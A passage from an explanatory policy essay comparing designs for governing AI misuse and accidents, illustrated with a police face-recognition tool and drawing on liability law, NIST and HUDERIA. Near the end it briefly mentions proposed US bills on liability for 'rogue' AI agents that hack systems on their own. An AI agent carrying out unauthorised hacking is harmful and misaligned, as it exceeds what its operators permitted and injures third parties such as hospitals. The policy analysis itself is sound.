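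The best argument for separate regimes is that people speak more freely to investigators who aren't trying to punish them. American pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but not if they broke the rules deliberately. A similar programme could encourage detectives to report near misses with face recognition, but it wouldn't protect an officer who used it to stalk someone.

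However, a safeguard against one danger can create another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 used such a door to lock the captain out, then flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on it. Regulators can reduce this problem by having safety and security staff review important safeguards together. That wouldn't help the marchers, though, because a suspected crime normally goes to the police. To cover the protest list, the hand-over rule would have to send the case to an independent prosecutor or inspectorate.

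An organisation covered by two regimes also has two sets of paperwork. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an expert discussion in which some participants argued that reconciling overlapping AI rules burdens small organisations and public bodies most. They were talking about differences between countries, but a small police force with two domestic regulators would have the same trouble. One remedy the participants discussed was a published map showing where compliance with one framework largely satisfies another.

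### A misuse module

A module leaves the existing framework in place and adds instructions for dealing with deliberate harm. The closest real example is NIST's generative AI profile, which supplements its general framework. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) collects 831 measures against AI risks from 13 documents, including 203 from the profile, more than from any other document.

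The same collection contains the best argument for a module. Saeri and colleagues sorted the measures by type rather than by the kind of harm, and 98% of them fitted into 23 groups. Several groups, such as monitoring after release and incident response, are meant for both misuse and failure. An organisation that already does these things for accidents can extend them with little extra work. However, the collection shows only what well-known documents recommend, not which measures work.

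For the police tool, a module could require the force to list who might misuse the tool, choose a control for each threat and name the person who runs that control. It should also require that the potential wrongdoer cannot overrule that person. A supervisor who reviews search logs would qualify as a control on the stalking officer but not on the commander, who can overrule the supervisor. The force would then have to find someone outside its chain of command or admit that it has no control against misuse by its own leaders.

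The weakness is that the underlying framework is usually voluntary, so a police force can skip the module or leave its own command off the list. Customers can require a supplier to follow the module, which works well for companies that need the business but badly for a police force, because it has no customers to lose.

A module also takes time to revise. NIST published its profile 18 months after the framework, while an attacker can change methods in an afternoon. The module should therefore tell organisations to update their own threat lists after each serious incident, without waiting for a new edition.

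### One list of pathways

The third design starts from a harm and lists every way it could happen, deliberate or not. Chin proposes something similar for catastrophic risks. He describes each risk by seven properties, including whether anyone intends it, whether the model succeeds or fails at its task, and whether a person or an AI system acts. The appropriate measures depend on these properties. The developer might check customers' identities and watch for malicious use if a risk is intentional, or study the causes of past incidents and make clearer who is accountable if it is unintentional. Chin then draws the steps from the source of danger to the harm and looks for places to intervene.

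Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who audit AI systems, likewise separate a risk from the mechanisms that produce it. For example, a model can leak personal data that a user typed in earlier or that it memorised during training, or it can pass one customer's data to another. They give memorisation the worst severity score if testers can recover 30% of the data, but set the threshold at 60% for data a user typed in, because that user had some idea of the exposure. They have no test yet for leaks between customers, but they keep a blank entry for that mechanism in their records, which is useful because it shows auditors what nobody has checked.

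Neither proposal is quite the full design. Galdon Clavell and colleagues keep "Security and Misuse" as a separate category, and Chin mentions AI surveillance only briefly, as a risk with properties similar to those of weapons.

The police tool shows what a full list could add. A list of marchers could be created in three ways. Staff might search the footage for someone who broke a window, and the tool might save every other match by default. An officer might compile a list out of private hostility, or the commander might order one. If the chances of these events in a given year were 30%, 5% and 10% (invented figures), and the events were independent, the chance of at least one list would be 1 − (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.9), or about 40%.

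If the supplier makes the tool delete all matches except the suspect's, the accidental pathway disappears and the total chance falls to about 15%. But the commander may have given few orders only because a saved list often existed already. If the chance of an order rises from 10% to 25%, the total chance is about 29%. Recording intent helps officials see which figures might change in response to a safeguard. They can treat the 30% as a property of the software, but the 10% might change because it depends on what the commander wants.

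This design works well when intent is unknown. Chin classifies the intent behind a sudden loss of control over AI as "variable" because a system could cause a catastrophe through competence alone. Similarly, investigators could start work on a leaked list before knowing whether someone leaked it on purpose.

No list of pathways to harm is complete, and an adversary will look for one that analysts missed. Chin concedes that each pathway in the paper is only one scenario and the choice of properties is subjective. Inviting outsiders to add pathways helps with both problems. It also helps when the deployer is the wrongdoer, because commanders are unlikely to list their own orders as a pathway to harm. But listing such an order can't stop it unless someone has the power to act on the list.

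### Liability for the harm

A court can make a supplier pay for a harm whether or not anyone meant to cause it. Under *strict liability*, the supplier pays even if it took reasonable care, while under a rule based on foreseeability, it pays if it failed to take reasonable precautions against a harm it should have expected.

Suppose police officers use a search tool to stalk 40 people a year, causing an average loss of €30,000 per person. Requiring a case number for every search would cost the supplier €200,000 a year and prevent half of these cases, avoiding €600,000 in losses, so a supplier that left out the requirement would probably be negligent. Once it added the requirement, it would owe nothing for the other 20 cases under the foreseeability rule, but €600,000 under strict liability. Strict liability gives it a continuing reason to look for better safeguards as officers find ways around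 the old ones, or to stop selling to careless forces.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive imposes something close to strict liability. It will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused a kind of damage the directive covers, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

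A user's crime does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. The directive's preamble gives the example of an outsider who exploits a security flaw. But a crime doesn't by itself prove a defect. The victim has to show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", but it is unclear how far this phrase covers crime. If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage the victim suffered, the court presumes a defect.

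The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. A privacy violation alone is not enough. A stalking victim who develops a medical condition could have a claim against the supplier, but most of the marchers could not. They might instead claim compensation from the police under data-protection law. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

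American negligence law addresses the crime more directly. Courts traditionally did not hold a careless person liable for harm that a criminal freely chose to cause. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, makes an exception when the likelihood of such a crime is what made the conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), for example, an appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The landlord knew that crime in the building was rising but no longer had a doorman.

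A supplier that knows officers use its tool for stalking is in a partly similar position. But landlords control their hallways and have a relationship with their tenants, while the supplier has probably never dealt with the officer's former partner, and courts are more reluctant to impose a duty to protect strangers. Product-liability law may offer another way to hold the supplier liable, although courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed.

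Legislators can also choose the opposite rule. Since 2005, Congress has protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with working guns. The Supreme Court relied on that law in 2025 when it rejected Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking by those agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

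The White House also favors lawsuits, but as an alternative to new rules (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Experts doubt that existing American law covers agents that act on their own. Hawley wants new regulations, which puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

A broader proposal, the SAFE AI Act, exists only as an outline. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and let the government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). If an agent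 hacked a hospital, the word "unintended" could let its developer argue that this part of the law didn't apply because a user had ordered the attack. A rule that covered all foreseeable hacking would avoid this argument.

Critics of liability worry that it will make suppliers withdraw useful products, or will bankrupt small companies that did nothing wrong. Insurance can spread the cost, and a foreseeability rule protects careful suppliers. Neither helps much with a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage. Liability also does little against repression, because people on a secret list don't know they have a claim and American officials often have immunity from lawsuits.

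### Limits on purpose, with outside oversight

The fifth design bans certain uses no matter how well the tool works, as the AI Act's prohibitions do, and gives someone outside the organisation the power to check that it complies. It first requires a way to decide which uses are unacceptable. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which can inform that decision.

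The assessment has four parts: an organisation studies the system and its context, consults the people the system may affect, assesses the possible harms and plans how to address them. It rates each harm by how serious it is, how many people it would affect and for how long, how reversible it is, and how likely it is. The organisation should repeat the assessment when the system's purpose changes. The Council of Europe gives the example of a face recognition system that is first used to verify people's identities and later to search a concert crowd for petty criminals.

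Early in the process, the organisation answers a set of "zero questions" to help decide whether to build or use the system at all. One covers the risk of misuse or abuse, including use beyond the system's intended purpose. If the organisation decides that a use is incompatible with human rights, it stops there. A later question covers malfunctions, misuse and malicious use together, so the organisation can consider the harm without first working out which one occurred.

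An honest assessment of the protest list would find that it exposes 10,000 people to punishment and may frighten others away from the next march. Deleting the list wouldn't make officers forget the names. The harm is also practically certain, because the organisation making the assessment ordered the list.

If harm can't be avoided, HUDERIA recommends reducing it, then restoring people to their earlier position, and finally compensating them. For the marchers, restoration would mean deleting the list and any records based on it, and reversing decisions such as a job refusal. An effective remedy would first have to include telling them that the list existed.

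HUDERIA has no legal force, and the authorities or the project team choose how to combine the ratings. An earlier, firmer proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), described tools to help organisations comply with a binding law. A questionnaire would have automatically determined which actions project teams should take. The teams would also have written an *assurance case*, a structured argument with evidence that they had met their goals. An outsider could have checked that argument step by step, but the four parts of the final method do not include an assurance case.

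HUDERIA protects people from a hostile deployer only if someone other than the deployer can reject the assessment. Local politicians sometimes have that power. In 2019 San Francisco banned its agencies from using face recognition and required them to get approval from the city's elected supervisors for other surveillance tools. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had several times asked neighbouring forces to run face-recognition searches for them. A purpose limit should therefore also cover results that an organisation gets from someone else.

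These rules will delay or prevent some valuable searches. If a child went missing at the march, the police might need to search the footage immediately. The rules could let them start at once and seek approval within a day, provided they delete the results if approval is refused. If police object that oversight would reveal their methods, a judge or inspector can examine the logs in private.

### How the designs compare

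| Design | Intent unknown | Adversary adapts | Deployer is the wrongdoer | Who must act | Legitimate use lost | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regimes | Works if suspicion is enough for a hand-over | Security staff plan for this, but gaps remain | Works only with an independent prosecutor | Two regulators and the organisation | Little, but more paperwork | Yes, if both regulators have legal powers |
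| Misuse module | Works | Works if the organisation keeps updating it | Fails unless an outsider runs the control | The organisation | Little | Only through contracts or new law |
| Pathway list | Works well | Shows which estimates may change | Fails unless outsiders can add pathways and act on them | The organisation | Little | Partly; it is hard to prove that a list is incomplete |
| Liability | Works well | Strict liability rewards continual improvement | Often fails because of immunity, secrecy or uncovered harms | Mainly the supplier | Possibly a lot, if suppliers withdraw | Yes, if victims know what happened and can prove it |
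| Purpose limits | Works well | Users look for loopholes | Works if the overseer is independent | The deployer and the overseer | Some urgent or valuable searches | Yes, if the overseer can see the logs |

The three police cases show the differences more concretely.

| Design | False match | Stalking officer | Protest list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regimes | Safety investigators look for the cause | They pass the case to criminal investigators when the logs look suspicious | The case goes back to the police, unless the rule names someone else |
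| Misuse module | The original framework deals with it | Case numbers and log reviews will probably deter or catch the officer | The force leaves its command off the list of threats, or finds that it has no control |
| Pathway list | Analysts find several causes and add checks for each | The search appears as a deliberate pathway with its own controls | Automatic deletion prevents accidental lists but not ordered ones |
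| Liability | The police may owe compensation; the supplier may too if a defect caused an injury the law covers | The officer is liable, and perhaps a supplier that omitted an obvious safeguard | The supplier usually owes nothing; the marchers may have a claim against the police |
| Purpose limits | Little effect, unless the rules also require other evidence before an arrest | The search is outside the permitted purposes, and an overseer can find it | The list is illegal, and an overseer who learns of it can have it deleted |

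Every design can do something about the stalking officer, because the force has reasons to stop that officer. Purpose limits are the only design aimed directly at the protest list, but they do the least about the false match, so no single design is enough for this tool.

### Which designs fit together?

The pathway list and the misuse module combine easily. The list can supply the module's threats, and it will also include accidents that lead to the same harm. Separate regimes can apply later, when something has gone wrong and investigators need different powers. Under this design, an organisation makes one plan for both kinds of harm, even if two bodies investigate afterwards.

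Purpose limits and liability also complement each other. Limits protect people whose losses are hard to price, while liability compensates people who have suffered injuries. Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data partly combines the two. It generally requires private companies to get written consent before collecting face scans, and lets people sue for fixed sums of $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Intent affects the amount but not whether the victim has a claim, which is a sensible way to use it. If the law covered the protest list, 10,000 marchers could claim a total of $10 million or $50 million. But it exempts public bodies and contractors working for them, so neither the police nor the supplier would pay.

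Liability works less well with the pathway list. A supplier that writes "officers may use this to stalk people" creates evidence that it foresaw the harm, so its lawyers may advise it to write less. Under the EU directive, a court can presume a defect if a supplier refuses to disclose relevant evidence, but that doesn't help if the supplier wrote nothing down. Regulators should therefore require the list, so that a missing pathway counts against the supplier more than an honest entry does.

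Liability can also discourage people from reporting their mistakes. If victims' lawyers could read every confidential report, detectives would soon stop filing them. Courts could keep the reports confidential while giving victims the search logs and test results, which contain the facts they need.

Outside approval also complicates liability, because a supplier whose tool passes an official assessment will say that it did everything the government asked and shouldn't have to pay. That defence is fair if the supplier told the assessors all it knew. It shouldn't protect a supplier that hid evidence of stalking, or one that learned of stalking later and did nothing.

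In the United States, the combination also depends on whether Congress overrides state law, which includes most negligence law. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the override also covered ordinary lawsuits, victims could lose claims they have now and would depend on whatever remedy the federal law gave them. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could add stronger protections.
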